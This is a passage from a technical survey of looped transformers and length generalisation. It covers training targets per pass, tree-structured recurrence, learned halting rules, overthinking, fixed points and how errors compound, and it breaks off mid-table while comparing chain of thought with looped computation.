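The fairest comparison is between the two smaller networks, because they are the pair matched for computation. The fixed 12-layer network has about three times as many weights as the four-layer looped one. But the looped network makes six passes on an average training example, so its depth is 24 layers, twice that of the fixed network.

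The seven-layer network failed on 11 to 19 swaps, though it was probably deep enough to handle them. Merrill and Sabharwal's six-layer transformers, which were wider, could track five objects for about 23 steps when the training data contained long sequences. The looped network's advantage here seems to come from both its additional depth and the kind of rule that shared weights encourage.

The looped networks' errors also grew faster than the number of swaps. The one-layer network was 90.6% accurate at an average of 15 swaps. If its chance of error were the same at every swap, it would be about 0.7% per swap, and accuracy at 30 swaps would be about 82%. The measured accuracy on 20 to 40 swaps was 4.6%. The same calculation gives about 99% for the larger looped network, but it reached only 35.1%. The learned step must therefore become less reliable on longer lists.

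The format of the list is part of the explanation. Jung and colleagues compared two input formats, each with and without a standard positional encoding. One format uses a single token for each swap. The other spells the swap out as a short sentence, with separate tokens for the two people and for words such as "swapped" and "balls". The table gives exact match for the one-layer looped network.

| Input format | Positional encoding | 2–10 swaps | 11–19 | 20–40 |
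|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token per swap | no | 100 | 90.6 | 4.6 |
| One token per swap | yes | 100 | 18.0 | 0.0 |
| Sentence per swap | no | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sentence per swap | yes | 100 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

When the swaps are written as sentences, the network has to work out which people belong to the same swap, and it learned to do this only when it was given positions. Positions were of little use on longer lists, because the later swaps appear at positions that never occurred in training. The best results came from an input format in which some of the work of identifying swaps was already done, so they may be weak evidence of how well the same networks would handle a story about five people exchanging balls.

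Repeating a pattern of positions can avoid unfamiliar positions. Jung and colleagues restarted the encoding every two swaps, so that swap 37 received the same position as swap 1. In a looped network with a six-layer block, this raised accuracy on 20 to 40 swaps from 19.3% without positions to 27.3%. The gain is uncertain because the runs overlapped: the three without positions ranged from 10.8% to 29.4%, and those with the repeating pattern ranged from 23.0% to 35.2%. Restarting every five swaps reduced accuracy to 2.9%.

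Adding layers to the block helped more than widening them. A block with four layers of width 256 has 3.3 million weights and reached 35.1% accuracy on puzzles with 20 to 40 swaps, while a single layer of width 512 has 3.7 million and reached 15.1%. Running 25% more passes than there were swaps also raised one network's accuracy from 20.0% to 29.4%. This suggests the network wasn't processing exactly one swap per pass, since it would then have finished before the extra passes. No network in the study got more than a fraction of a percent of the puzzles with 40 to 80 swaps entirely right.

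### Choosing the training target for each pass

Jung and colleagues, like Fan and colleagues, trained their networks only on the answer after the final pass, so the networks could compute anything in the earlier passes. A designer can instead give every pass a target, and can either match the number of passes to the input or choose it at random.

In *PAR*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared these options on the same network. They started from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with 24 layers, and turned its middle eight layers into a loop. The first eight layers run once to encode the problem, and the last eight turn the current state into an answer. Each pass through the loop uses a layer of weights to combine the encoded problem with the previous state.

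Their main method, progress-aligned recurrence, trains the model so that its answer after pass k matches the correct state after k moves. For the three swaps in the puzzle at the start, the targets for a question about Dan's ball would be yellow, yellow and red. The method also rescales each token's vector after every pass to the size it had after the first, because otherwise the sizes can drift over a long run.

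The comparison used rearrangements of five objects. Training problems had up to 16 moves and asked what one box contained. The table shows each run's accuracy at 256 moves, and chance is 20%.

| Training target | Passes in training | Rescaling | Accuracy at 256 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer after every pass | random | yes | 21, 21 |
| Final answer after the last pass | one per move | no | 15 |
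| Final answer after the last pass | one per move | yes | 26, 19, 36 |
| Current state after each pass | random | no | 16 |
| Current state after each pass | one per move | no | 20 |
| Current state after each pass | random | yes | 75, 30 |
| Current state after each pass | one per move | yes | 100, 100, 99 |

Both parts of the method, rescaling and training on the current state, are necessary. Rescaling did little for networks trained on the final answer, and networks trained on the current state stayed near chance without rescaling. Matching the number of passes to the number of moves also worked better than choosing the number of passes at random.

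In a harder version with up to 32 moves in training, the network had to get all five boxes right. At 512 moves, it averaged 95.5% accuracy over six runs, compared with 55.7% reported for the Recurrent Looped Transformer, an earlier looped design. The network generalised much further than those in Jung and colleagues' experiments, but its training also supplied much more information.

Adding layers without a loop didn't achieve the same effect. Wang and colleagues replaced the loop with four separate copies of the middle layers, making a 48-layer network. After training on up to 16 moves, it scored 39% at 32 moves and 14% at 64. Adding the loop to a network that had already learned to solve 16 moves in a single pass also failed. The network kept its one-pass solution, and its accuracy fell just beyond the training range.

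Intermediate states are easy to generate for a puzzle but often unavailable for other problems. Wang and colleagues found a way to train a network without supplying them in tasks where the beginning of a problem is itself a valid problem. For example, the first five moves of a 12-move list form a five-move puzzle. The network solves this shorter puzzle, and its answer becomes the target for pass five of the longer one. This works because training begins with puzzles short enough to learn from final answers. The best version of this method reached 85% at 256 moves.

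Larger language models gave less consistent results. At 256 moves, models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters averaged 72%, 58% and 81% over three runs each. The best run of each size scored 100%, so all three sizes could represent the right step but didn't reliably learn it in training.

### When a target for every pass does harm

*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (Chen, 2026) found that supervising every pass made results worse. One of its tasks was to decide whether a path connects two nodes of a graph. The network could attend only along edges, so information could travel one edge per pass, as in a graph network. Chen drew the number of passes at random, independently of the graph, and trained only on the answer after the last pass. Accuracy stayed at chance when the network made fewer passes than the path had edges, and rose abruptly to nearly perfect once it made enough. This also held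 for paths longer than those in training, on which fixed-depth networks barely did better than chance.

Training on the answer after every pass consistently reduced this ability in networks of width 256 or more, probably because the early passes don't yet have the information needed to answer. If the target node is six edges away, no information about it has arrived after three passes, and the network can reduce its error only by guessing from clues such as each node's number of edges. Such clues encourage the shortcuts that Ye and colleagues found in fixed-depth transformers. Wang and colleagues' networks also stayed near chance when they had to give the final answer after every pass.

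The two studies therefore agree more than they appear to. A target for each pass helps if the network can compute it by that pass and does harm otherwise.

Path-finding was nevertheless a weak point for progress-aligned recurrence. Wang and colleagues trained it on paths of up to five edges and measured the distance at which accuracy dropped halfway to chance. That distance was 2.6 times the training limit, compared with 3.3 times for networks trained on the final answer alone. They argue that a search spreads outwards in parallel and so has no single correct state after each pass. The set of nodes reached so far would be a natural target, and graph networks that imitate breadth-first search use it, but it doesn't fit into the single answer token that Wang and colleagues' network produces.

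On some tasks, looping made the network smaller but didn't increase accuracy. On nested logical expressions and on questions about relationships described in text, the accuracy of Chen's looped networks came within two percentage points of that of fixed-depth transformers with 4 to 6.4 times as many weights.

### Combining facts stored in the weights

In all these tasks the input contains everything the network needs. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, studied questions that also require facts learned in training. To name the spouse of the performer of the song "Imagine", a model must first recall that John Lennon performed it and then that he married Yoko Ono. A fixed-depth transformer may store the fact about Lennon's marriage only in its early layers, which have already run by the time later layers identify him. A looped network runs those early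 layers again on the next pass, so it can still use the fact.

Kohli and colleagues tested this with an artificial set of 40,000 facts. Training combined 95% of the facts into two-step questions and presented the other 5% only on their own. Fixed-depth transformers never learned to combine the facts in that 5%, however long they trained. Looped networks learned to, even with only two passes, but only long after they had memorised the training set.

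For longer chains of facts, the researchers compared a fixed number of passes with a number drawn at random for each batch, usually between 2 and 8. They did not match the number of passes to the length of the chain, because outside artificial tasks no one knows in advance how many steps a question needs. Drawing the number at random worked best, and running more passes at test time let the networks answer questions that needed more steps than any in training. The networks still failed on very long chains, partly because too many passes turned correct answers into wrong ones.

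Random numbers of passes did better than a fixed number in this experiment, but in Wang and colleagues' experiment they did worse than numbers matched to the steps required. Matching seems preferable when the number of steps is known, and random numbers are a reasonable substitute when it isn't.

### Combining inputs in a tree

The number of passes all these networks need grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps in the problem. But in tasks such as the ball puzzle, the steps can be grouped in pairs. *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (Pert, Alrajeh and Russo, 2026) presents a network that always groups them this way. It repeats one operation that merges two neighbouring vectors into one. Eight symbols become four vectors after the first round, two after the second and one after the third. The final vector determines the answer.

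The number of rounds is $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$, so a string of 40 symbols takes 6 rounds and a string of 500 takes 9. Going from 40 symbols in training to 500 takes 460 extra passes for a network that makes one pass per symbol, but only three extra rounds for the tree. The total work also stays low, because merging n vectors into one takes n − 1 merges regardless of the number of rounds. The network stops when one vector remains, so no one has to choose the number of rounds.

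The tree gives the same result as reading from left to right only if the operation is associative, meaning that merging a with b and then with c equals merging a with the result of b and c. Pert and colleagues encourage this by building the operation around a sum:

$$h_i \odot h_j = W\big(V_1(g_i \circ h_i) + V_2(g_j \circ h_j)\big).$$

The formula leaves out constant terms. The vectors $g_i$ and $g_j$ come from a small network that takes both vectors being merged as input. They determine how much of each entry to keep, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. W, V₁ and V₂ start as identity matrices, so the operation begins close to a weighted sum, which training then adjusts. If a round has an odd number of vectors, the last one passes through the merge unchanged.

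They trained it on 21 tasks with strings of 1 to 40 symbols and tested it on strings of 41 to 500. It scored 100% on 18 of the tasks. The table compares it on four tasks with a transformer and a classic recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and updates a single running state. The transformer uses a positional scheme that favours nearby tokens.

| Task | Recurrent network | Transformer | Tree |
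|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100 | 49.9 | 100 |
| Remembering the first of many symbols | 82.2 | 56.0 | 100 |
| Modular arithmetic | 100 | 54.4 | 100 |
| Brackets nested up to 12 deep | 92.7 | 84.4 | 96.0 |

The second task shows an advantage of the tree over reading in order. In a string of 500 symbols, the recurrent network must preserve the first symbol through 499 further updates, any of which could lose it. In the tree, every symbol goes through nine rounds.

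The choice of operation matters too. On modular arithmetic, simply adding the vectors scored 32.6%, although addition is perfectly associative, while three other operations scored between 60.8% and 82.3%. Training therefore has to find an operation that both preserves the right information and allows any grouping.

The tree's three imperfect results, between 96.0% and 98.5%, were all on brackets nested at least six deep. Pert and colleagues attribute them to short training strings, because a merge has to handle every pair of partial strings that can occur, and some pairs are very rare in strings of up to 40 symbols. When they trained on strings of up to 100 symbols, accuracy rose to at least 99.9% on all three tasks. Henry and colleagues found something similar on their alphabet task, where slightly longer training strings helped far more than additional short ones.

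The tree works less well on ListOps, a task with nested expressions such as "the maximum of 2, the minimum of 4 and 7, and 1". Its training expressions had 5 to 40 symbols and were nested up to three deep. It scored 67.8% on test expressions of up to 80 symbols, the longest with the same nesting depth and similar list sizes. It scored 41.5% on expressions of 101 to 200 symbols with longer lists and nesting up to five deep. The transformer scored 55.1% and 25.8% on the same two tests.

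The fixed tree often splits these expressions partway through an operation. The fragment "the maximum of 2, the minimum of 4" has no value yet, so its vector has to record which operations are unfinished and the intermediate result of each. ListOps also includes medians, which require storing every number in an unfinished list. The vector has a fixed size, but the information it must hold grows with the depth of the nesting and the length of the lists.

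## Choosing the number of steps, and what goes wrong in long runs

A network that merges vectors in a tree stops when one vector is left. Other looped networks need a halting rule, which either uses a number of steps supplied from outside the network or depends on what the network has computed so far.

| Halting rule | Adapts to length | Adapts to difficulty at equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of steps for every input | no | no |
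| Number calculated from n | yes | no |
| Stopping probability learned in training | can | can |
| Stop when the network is confident | can, if confident answers are usually right | same condition |
| Stop when another step changes nothing | can, if the network settles | same condition |

Fan and colleagues' rule of one pass per digit calculates the number of passes from n alone. Such a rule gives 80 passes to any list of 80 swaps, even if every swap is between Ann and Ben. It also gives all mazes of the same size the same number of passes, whether the exit is next to the entrance or at the end of a long path. Someone who knows how hard each instance is could supply a better number, but finding this out often requires solving the instance first.

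A network that chooses its own number of steps can't always find the smallest number that is enough. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, points out that finding it in every case would require solving the halting problem, which means deciding whether any given program ever stops. No algorithm can do that, so Graves settles for a trade-off between accuracy and speed.

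### Learning a stopping probability

Graves's method adds a halting unit to a network that repeats a step. After step n, the unit computes a number $h_n$ between 0 and 1 from the current state. The network stops at the first step N at which the running total of these numbers reaches 1 − ε, where ε is 0.01:

$$N = \min\Big\{n : \sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i \ge 1-\varepsilon\Big\}, \qquad p_n = \begin{cases} h_n & \text{if } n < N\\[2pt] R = 1-\sum_{i<N} h_i & \text{if } n = N. \end{cases}$$

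The halting probabilities $p_n$ add up to 1, and the network's output is the average of its outputs at all N steps, weighted by $p_n$. Here is an example that stops at step 4:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting unit $h_n$ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Running total | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Weight $p_n$ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Nothing so far penalises long runs, so training adds τ(N + R) to the loss, which is 4.2τ in the example. N changes only in jumps, so it provides no gradient for training. Training therefore treats N as constant and reduces R by raising the earlier $h_n$. Once their total passes the threshold, N drops by one.

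The researcher has to choose the penalty τ by hand, and results depend heavily on it. Graves tested the method on the parity of vectors with 64 entries. A simple network without extra steps had an error rate of almost 40%, while adaptive networks averaged under 5% when τ was 0.03 or less. With low penalties, however, equally accurate networks used very different numbers of steps, so the number a network uses is a poor measure of how many the problem requires.

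Averaging also lets a network run for many steps with little penalty. In one variant, Graves penalised the expected number of steps. The networks gave nearly all the weight to step 1 but kept running, then produced final vectors so large that they dominated the average despite their tiny weight.

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, removed the averaging of outputs. Their halting unit gives the chance $\lambda_n$ of stopping at step n if the network hasn't stopped before. The probability $p_n$ of stopping at exactly step n then follows from the same formula as in Tang and colleagues' graph network. That network uses the probabilities to average its states, whereas PonderNet averages the losses of the separate answers during training. In use, it makes a random draw at each step to decide whether to stop, and returns the answer from the step where it stops. Each answer therefore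 has to be good on its own. The full loss is

$$\sum_n p_n\,\mathcal{L}(y,\hat y_n) \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, p_G(\lambda_p)\big),$$

where KL measures how far the stopping probabilities are from those of a process that stops with the same chance $\lambda_p$ at every step. Such a process runs for $1/\lambda_p$ steps on average. This term also keeps some probability on every number of steps, so training tries out long runs as well as short ones. The choice of $\lambda_p$ matters less than the choice of τ. With $\lambda_p$ = 0.1, which suggests ten steps, networks settled on about three for parity, and they failed only when $\lambda_p$ suggested roughly one step.

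Banino and colleagues then trained on vectors of 96 entries with 1 to 48 of them non-zero, and tested on vectors with 49 to 96 non-zero entries. PonderNet was almost perfect, while Graves's method stayed at chance. PonderNet's average number of steps rose from about three to five. This shows a network taking more steps on harder inputs, but it isn't length generalisation, because every vector had 96 entries. Five steps are far too few to go through the entries one by one, and Graves suspected that such networks find the parity of whole chunks and then combine the results.

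### Curves, mazes and sums

Other halting rules use the network's answer. A network can stop when it gives one answer a high enough probability, or when another step changes nothing, as Mohsenvand's discrete graph network does. Neither rule needs a halting unit, but a network can give a wrong answer a high probability, or stay unchanged for a while before it has made any progress. Veerabadran, Ravishankar and colleagues (2023) note in *Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels* that a maze-solving network typically marks no squares as part of the path in its first few steps. A rule that waits for a stable output could stop the network during those steps.

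One study compared a stability rule with Graves's learned halting on mazes and on PathFinder. Each PathFinder image contains two long dashed curves among shorter distracting ones. Two discs mark ends of the long curves, and the network must decide whether both discs lie on the same curve. All PathFinder images are 160 × 160 pixels, so longer curves make the task harder without making the input larger. The networks were trained on curves of 9, 14 and 18 dashes and on mazes of 9 × 9 and 15 × 15. The table shows accuracy on harder instances. Chance accuracy is 50% on PathFinder and 0% on mazes, where an answer counts as correct only if every pixel is right.

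| Network and halting rule | 21 dashes | 24 dashes | 19 × 19 maze | 25 × 25 maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocRNN, learned halting | 92.9 | 85.8 | 86.8 | 50.0 |
| ConvGRU, learned halting | 82.6 | 74.1 | 75.1 | 46.9 |
| hConvGRU, same steps as in training | 64.2 | 58.4 | 16.2 | 5.3 |
| hConvGRU, stops when stable | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.3 | 21.4 |

All three are recurrent networks for images. Because the networks with learned halting also have different designs, the table can't show how much of their advantage comes from the halting rule. The two hConvGRU rows are easier to compare. Waiting for stability tripled accuracy on 19 × 19 mazes but reduced accuracy on curves to chance. (The fixed-step results for curves come from a single run, because two others failed to train.)

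The networks learned to take more steps on harder inputs. On PathFinder, they usually stopped after four to six steps on curves of 9 dashes, and LocRNN took nine on most curves of 21 or 24. Nine is fewer than the 12 steps that training allowed, so the PathFinder results don't test very long runs. On mazes, the number of steps rose with the length of each maze's solution.

Ibrahimli, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Recurrence as Algorithmic Time for Length Generalization in Addition*, tested learned halting on longer inputs. They used PonderNet's method to train a one-layer looped transformer to add decimal numbers. The numbers were written with the last digit first so that carries travel in reading order. The network had no positional encodings and no hints about which digits belong together. It chose the number of passes separately for each answer digit.

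| Training digits | Over 99% exact match up to | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 13 digits | 1.3 |
| 1–20 | 34 digits | 1.7 |
| 1–40 | 72 digits | 1.8 |

The number of passes grew roughly in proportion to the length of the answer, and kept growing beyond the training range. To see why, Ibrahimli and colleagues checked after each pass which answer digits they could read from the network's vectors. Earlier digits became readable on earlier passes, and the stopping probability rose after a digit had become readable. Because they observed the network without intervening on it, their results don't prove that it needs this order to get the sum right.

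A comparison network trained on up to 20 digits made 40 passes on every input and had no halting unit. It learned the training lengths but did far worse on sums of 21 to 30 digits, even though 40 passes is more than one for each digit of the answer. So the failure probably wasn't due to too few passes, and learning when to stop seems to have changed what the block learned. But the comparison network had only one run, while the network with halting had three. The study also reports the number of passes by length, not by how far carries travel, so we know that the network adapts to length but not whether it adapts to difficulty.

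*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* gives more evidence that the halting rule affects what a network learns. When its looped transformers learned binary addition with exactly n passes for each sum, runs that were equally accurate in the training range varied widely on longer sums, where their accuracy had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Many runs gave the right answer only within a narrow range of passes. Training with a random number of passes within 5 of n made the runs more alike, raised typical accuracy and widened the range of passes that gave the right answer. Training with a number within 10 of n kept the runs similar but lowered accuracy again.

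The study also distinguishes two scores. Accuracy with hindsight takes each network's answer from whichever pass turned out to be right, which requires knowing the solution. The other score uses the pass that the halting rule picks. A large gap between them means the network reached the right answer but the rule stopped at the wrong time. The study's own rule, which learns by trial and error which numbers of passes give a low loss, had the best accuracy with hindsight and the least variation between runs on three of four tasks. However, it could also make a network settle firmly on a computation that fails on longer inputs.

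### Overthinking

Extra steps can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Kohli and colleagues saw this in their looped networks, and Tang and colleagues' graph networks lost some accuracy when they ran many more rounds than they needed. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call this overthinking. They started from the maze networks of Schwarzschild and colleagues, which received the maze only once, before the first pass. Each pass can distort the stored maze slightly, and after hundreds of passes the network may no longer have an accurate copy.

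Their first remedy, recall, gives the block the original input again on every pass. The looped transformers described earlier do this by adding E(x).

Recall doesn't stop a network from learning that pass 30 is the last one and doing something there that makes no sense at pass 31. Bansal and colleagues therefore changed the training as well. For each batch, the network first runs for a random number of passes, n, without any learning. It then continues for another random number, k, and training adjusts the weights so that these k passes lead to the solution. With n = 12 and k = 7, for example, the network has to finish the job in seven passes, starting from whatever state it had reached after twelve. The loss combines this with the usual loss after the maximum of m passes:

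$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{m} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{progressive}}, \qquad n + k \le m.$$

Because the starting point varies, the block can't depend on how many passes have already happened. It is also trained to improve partial solutions that contain its own mistakes.

With m = 30, networks trained on strings of 32 bits computed running parities for strings of 512 bits, while earlier networks of this kind had reached 48 bits. Networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes solved 59 × 59 mazes and had high success rates at 201 × 201. The networks with both remedies did best on all the tasks and could run for thousands of passes without losing the answer.

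### Whether successful networks settle

Bansal and colleagues explained this stability by saying that their networks converge to a fixed point, a state that another pass leaves unchanged:

$$H^* = F(H^* + E(x)).$$

If every pass halves the distance to the fixed point $H^*$, ten passes reduce it about a thousandfold. A disturbance would shrink just as fast. If the readout gives the right answer at $H^*$, overthinking can't happen, and stopping when nothing changes is a safe rule.

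Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) proposed a broader condition in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*. A network is path-independent if, given enough passes, it ends in the same long-run behaviour whatever state it starts from. They studied equilibrium models, looped networks that take their answer from a fixed point. Path independence correlated strongly with accuracy on problems harder than those in training. It also predicted which individual problems a network would get right, provided the network did well on the training distribution. The link is more than a correlation, because training changes that encouraged path independence improved accuracy on harder problems, and changes that penalised it reduced accuracy.

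Path independence helps because a mistake in the middle of a run is like a new starting state. The Bellman–Ford algorithm has this property in only one direction. Later rounds use the neighbours' values to correct a node's distance if it is mistakenly raised, but a distance that is too low stays too low because the update always takes the minimum.

*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) tests the fixed-point explanation on maze networks. It takes the best maze solver from each of the two earlier studies and follows its states from pass 3,001 to pass 3,400. The network from Anil and colleagues always settled at a fixed point, but the one from Bansal and colleagues rarely did. On 9 × 9 mazes, the second network's states settled in 15 cases out of 100 and alternated between two points in 79. On 59 × 59 mazes,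 they alternated between two points in 98 cases out of 100 and jumped back and forth between two closed loops in the other two.

This network nevertheless solved every test maze of up to 99 × 99 squares when it had 3,000 passes. The network that always settled to a fixed point became less accurate on mazes larger than 59 × 59. Reaching a fixed point is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct answer. Path independence fits these results better, since it allows a network to end in a cycle as long as it reaches the same cycle wherever it starts.

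A halting rule that waits until the state stops changing would never stop a network whose state cycles between two points, even if both points give the correct path. Comparing successive answers instead of successive states would avoid this problem, but the rule could still stop the network before it has made progress.

Knutson and colleagues also made the mazes harder in ways other than size. In every training maze, the start was a dead end and there were no loops, so only one route led to the exit. When the start could have several open neighbours, accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72% for Bansal and colleagues' network and to 94% for the other network, and extra passes didn't help. When mazes contained loops, accuracy dropped sharply for both networks, and running more than 30 passes didn't help either.

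The failures on loops show that the first network had learned an approximation of dead-end filling. This simple method blocks any square with only one open neighbour, apart from the start and exit, and repeats until no such square is left. What remains is the solution and any loops. On 143,000 mazes of various kinds, the network's output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including when the answer was wrong. The match is only approximate because the network, unlike dead-end filling, has difficulty when the start has several neighbours.

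Adding a small share of mazes with loops to the training data greatly improved accuracy on such mazes, but made the networks worse at solving larger mazes. More passes had let the original network continue a method that worked for mazes like those in training, but didn't make it switch methods when that one was wrong.

### Inside two looped transformers

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) looked for the steps themselves inside looped transformers. In their main task, the network is given a starting entity and a list of relations to follow, for example from a person to their teacher and then to the teacher's employer. No relation in their artificial data sends two entities to the same entity, so a mistake early in the list usually changes the final answer, as in the ball puzzle. The networks trained on lists of up to 11 relations and learned only from the final answers.

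The first of the two networks studied follows Fan and colleagues' design. It runs as many passes as the input is long and adds the input again on every pass. The second follows Kohli and colleagues' design, which uses 2 to 8 passes in training regardless of input length and receives the input only once. The designs also differ in other details, so the halting rule alone may not explain the differences in their results.

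In the matched network, the vector at the answer position holds the current entity. On each pass, this position attends to the next relation in the list and applies it. When Liang and colleagues replaced this vector with one from another list, the network applied the next relation in the original list to the other list's entity. This happened in 95.2% of cases at relation 14, which is beyond the training range.

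The network has no positional encodings, so it needs some other way to find the next relation. Liang and colleagues found that each relation's vector changes once the network has used it. They call it "live" when its turn comes and "consumed" two passes later. They averaged the difference between these two states over relations 5 to 11, which gave them a vector v that seemed to mark a relation as ready for use. They then tested it on relation 14 of longer lists:

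| Vector for relation 14 | Correct entity after that step |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93.8% |
| Replaced by its consumed version | 9.4% |
| Consumed version plus v | 93.8% |
| Consumed version plus a random vector of the same size | 9.4% |

With the consumed version, the network skips relation 14. Adding v makes it use the relation again, although the relation is the same in every row. The network therefore uses the same marker at positions it never saw in training, which helps to explain how it generalises. The percentages refer to the entity after that one step. The network's final answers on lists of 19 relations were correct 70.3% of the time.

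The other network spreads its work along the list. The entity after relation k appears at the position of relation k, and each pass extends these results by one or two positions. Here too, a vector can contain the right information in a form the network can't use. Five passes after an entity first appeared, Liang and colleagues could still read it correctly in 96.9% of cases. But when they used the older vector as the starting point for the next relation, the network gave the right result a probability of 0.038, compared with 0.650 for a fresh vector. Adding the average difference between fresh and old vectors to the older vector raised the probability to 0.698.

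Both mechanisms weaken on long lists. The matched network's accuracy fell from 100% with 11 relations to 1.6% with 29. One reason is that the marker fades. The difference between live and consumed vectors, measured along the direction found at early relations, shrank from 28.0 at relation 11 to 9.1 at relation 23. The answer position also attends to the whole list, so relations the network hasn't reached yet can disturb it. To test this, Liang and colleagues ran the network on lists of 29 relations and on copies cut to the first 19, then copied the answer vector from the short run into the long run at the same pass. Accuracy on relations 12 to 19 rose from 5.5% to 83.6%, almost exactly the same as in the short run.

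In the other network, the entities themselves become less distinct. The average peak probability of the right entity fell from 0.982 after five relations to 0.713 after sixteen. More passes didn't fix this. On lists of 19 relations, accuracy peaked at 40.6% with 15 passes and was 23.4% with 30.

Neither network has a good way to recover from a mistake. The matched network overwrites its only copy of the current entity on every pass. The other network keeps earlier entities, but they have aged by the time it would need them again. In a separate test of the matched network on 64 lists of 19 relations, 21 runs made a mistake before the last steps. Two of these later reached a correct entity again, but neither stayed correct, and only one of the 21 ended with the right answer.

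### How errors compound

Suppose a network performs each step correctly with probability q, errors are independent, and no later step corrects them. The chance that a run of K steps contains no error is then

$$q^K.$$

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If a run is ten times as long, the error rate per step must be ten times lower to keep the same accuracy. A test on short inputs can easily miss the difference between a network that is 99.9% reliable per step and one that is 99.99% reliable, because both look almost perfect at ten steps.

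Independence matters because errors may cluster. If a network fails at every step on one input in a hundred and never on the others, its average reliability per step is 99%, but it still gets 99% of inputs right after 100 steps. Liang and colleagues use a more general formula that doesn't need independence:

$$S_K(n) = \prod_{k=1}^{K}\big(1-h_k(n)\big).$$

Here $h_k(n)$ is the chance of a first error at step k on an input of length n, given that all earlier steps were right. It can change with both k and n, as it does in their matched network. An accuracy of 70.3% after 19 relations corresponds to about 98.2% per step. At that rate, accuracy after 29 relations would be 58%, but they measured 1.6%, which corresponds to about 87% per step. The longer list made even the early steps less reliable. In their separate test on lists of 29 relations, the first error came at about the eighth pass on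 average, well within the number of steps the network had practised.

The ability to correct errors changes the outcome of a long run more than a modest gain in reliability does. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of spoiling a correct state and a 10% chance of repairing a wrong one. Accuracy then levels off at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, however long the run. Training a network to continue from imperfect states, as Bansal and colleagues do, could therefore matter a great deal for long runs.

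In some tasks, errors can also disappear without any help from the network. In parity, two wrong flips cancel out. If each step independently has a 1% chance of error, the final answer after 100 steps is right about 57% of the time, although only 37% of runs have no errors. In another of Liang and colleagues' tasks, each step multiplies a running number by an input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number M. If M is 30 and the next two inputs are 5 and 6, any starting number s becomes 5s + 1 and then 30s + 7, which leaves a remainder of 7, so nothing before those two steps, including any mistake, affects the result. When M is prime, only multiplying by a multiple of M can erase the effect of earlier steps.

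The matched network generalised to longer inputs for all five composite values of M that Liang and colleagues tested, but for only one of the three primes (11). With M = 50, they could barely read the correct early numbers from its vectors, and could read the sequence clearly only near the end. The network could therefore give correct answers on long inputs without keeping an accurate record of most of the steps.

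## Writing intermediate steps as tokens

A looped network keeps its intermediate results in vectors, while a transformer using chain of thought writes them as tokens. In a fixed-depth transformer with L layers, attention in each layer reads what the layer below computed for earlier tokens, so information only moves upwards through the layers. The transformer can return a result from the top layer to the bottom one only by writing it as a token. Each written token therefore allows L more layers of sequential computation, and T tokens give a depth of L·T.

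A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries less than 16 bits of information, whereas a looped network passes on whole vectors. But the tokens stay in the text, so the memory grows with each one. The chain ends when the model writes an end token, so training can make T depend on both the length and the difficulty of the problem.

The total cost follows from counting attention scores. The software stores the vectors that attention needs from earlier tokens, so the model processes each token only once. Token number i attends to i tokens, including itself. With an input of n tokens and T written ones, each layer computes

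$$1 + 2 + \dots + (n+T) = \frac{(n+T)(n+T+1)}{2}$$

scores. For an input of 100 tokens, writing 1,000 tokens takes about 0.6 million scores per layer, and writing 10,000 takes about 51 million. The rest of the layer's work grows only in proportion to n + T.

How much the written tokens add depends on how fast T grows with n. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a slightly idealised transformer can carry out t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. (A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes one cell of a tape at a time, following a fixed table of rules.) Conversely, roughly t² + n² steps are enough for a Turing machine to imitate a transformer that writes t tokens, which matches the count above.

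| Written tokens | Attention scores | What the transformer can express |
|---|---|---|
| about log n | about n² | nothing outside TC0 |
| about n | about n² | state tracking, and all other regular languages |
| about n² | about n⁴ | also whether a path leads from one node to another in a directed graph |
| any fixed power of n | polynomial | exactly the problems in P |

Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large transformer a polynomial number of times is probably impractical. Real models also have a maximum text length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), gives 256,000 tokens as an example. Processing a text that long requires computing about 33 billion attention scores per layer.

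### Size and depth of a computation

Any fixed calculation can be drawn as a graph with one node for each input and each intermediate result, and arrows to each result from the values it depends on. The graph's size is its number of nodes, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the answer. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, proved that a chain of thought can evaluate such a graph with a number of tokens proportional to its size. A looped network needs a number of passes proportional to the graph's depth.

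Take the expression (2 + 3) × (4 + 2) − (6 − 2) × (1 + 2), which has seven operations on three levels:

| Step | Chain of thought writes | Looped network computes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 5, 6, 4 and 3 |
| 2 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 5 × 6 = 30 and 4 × 3 = 12 |
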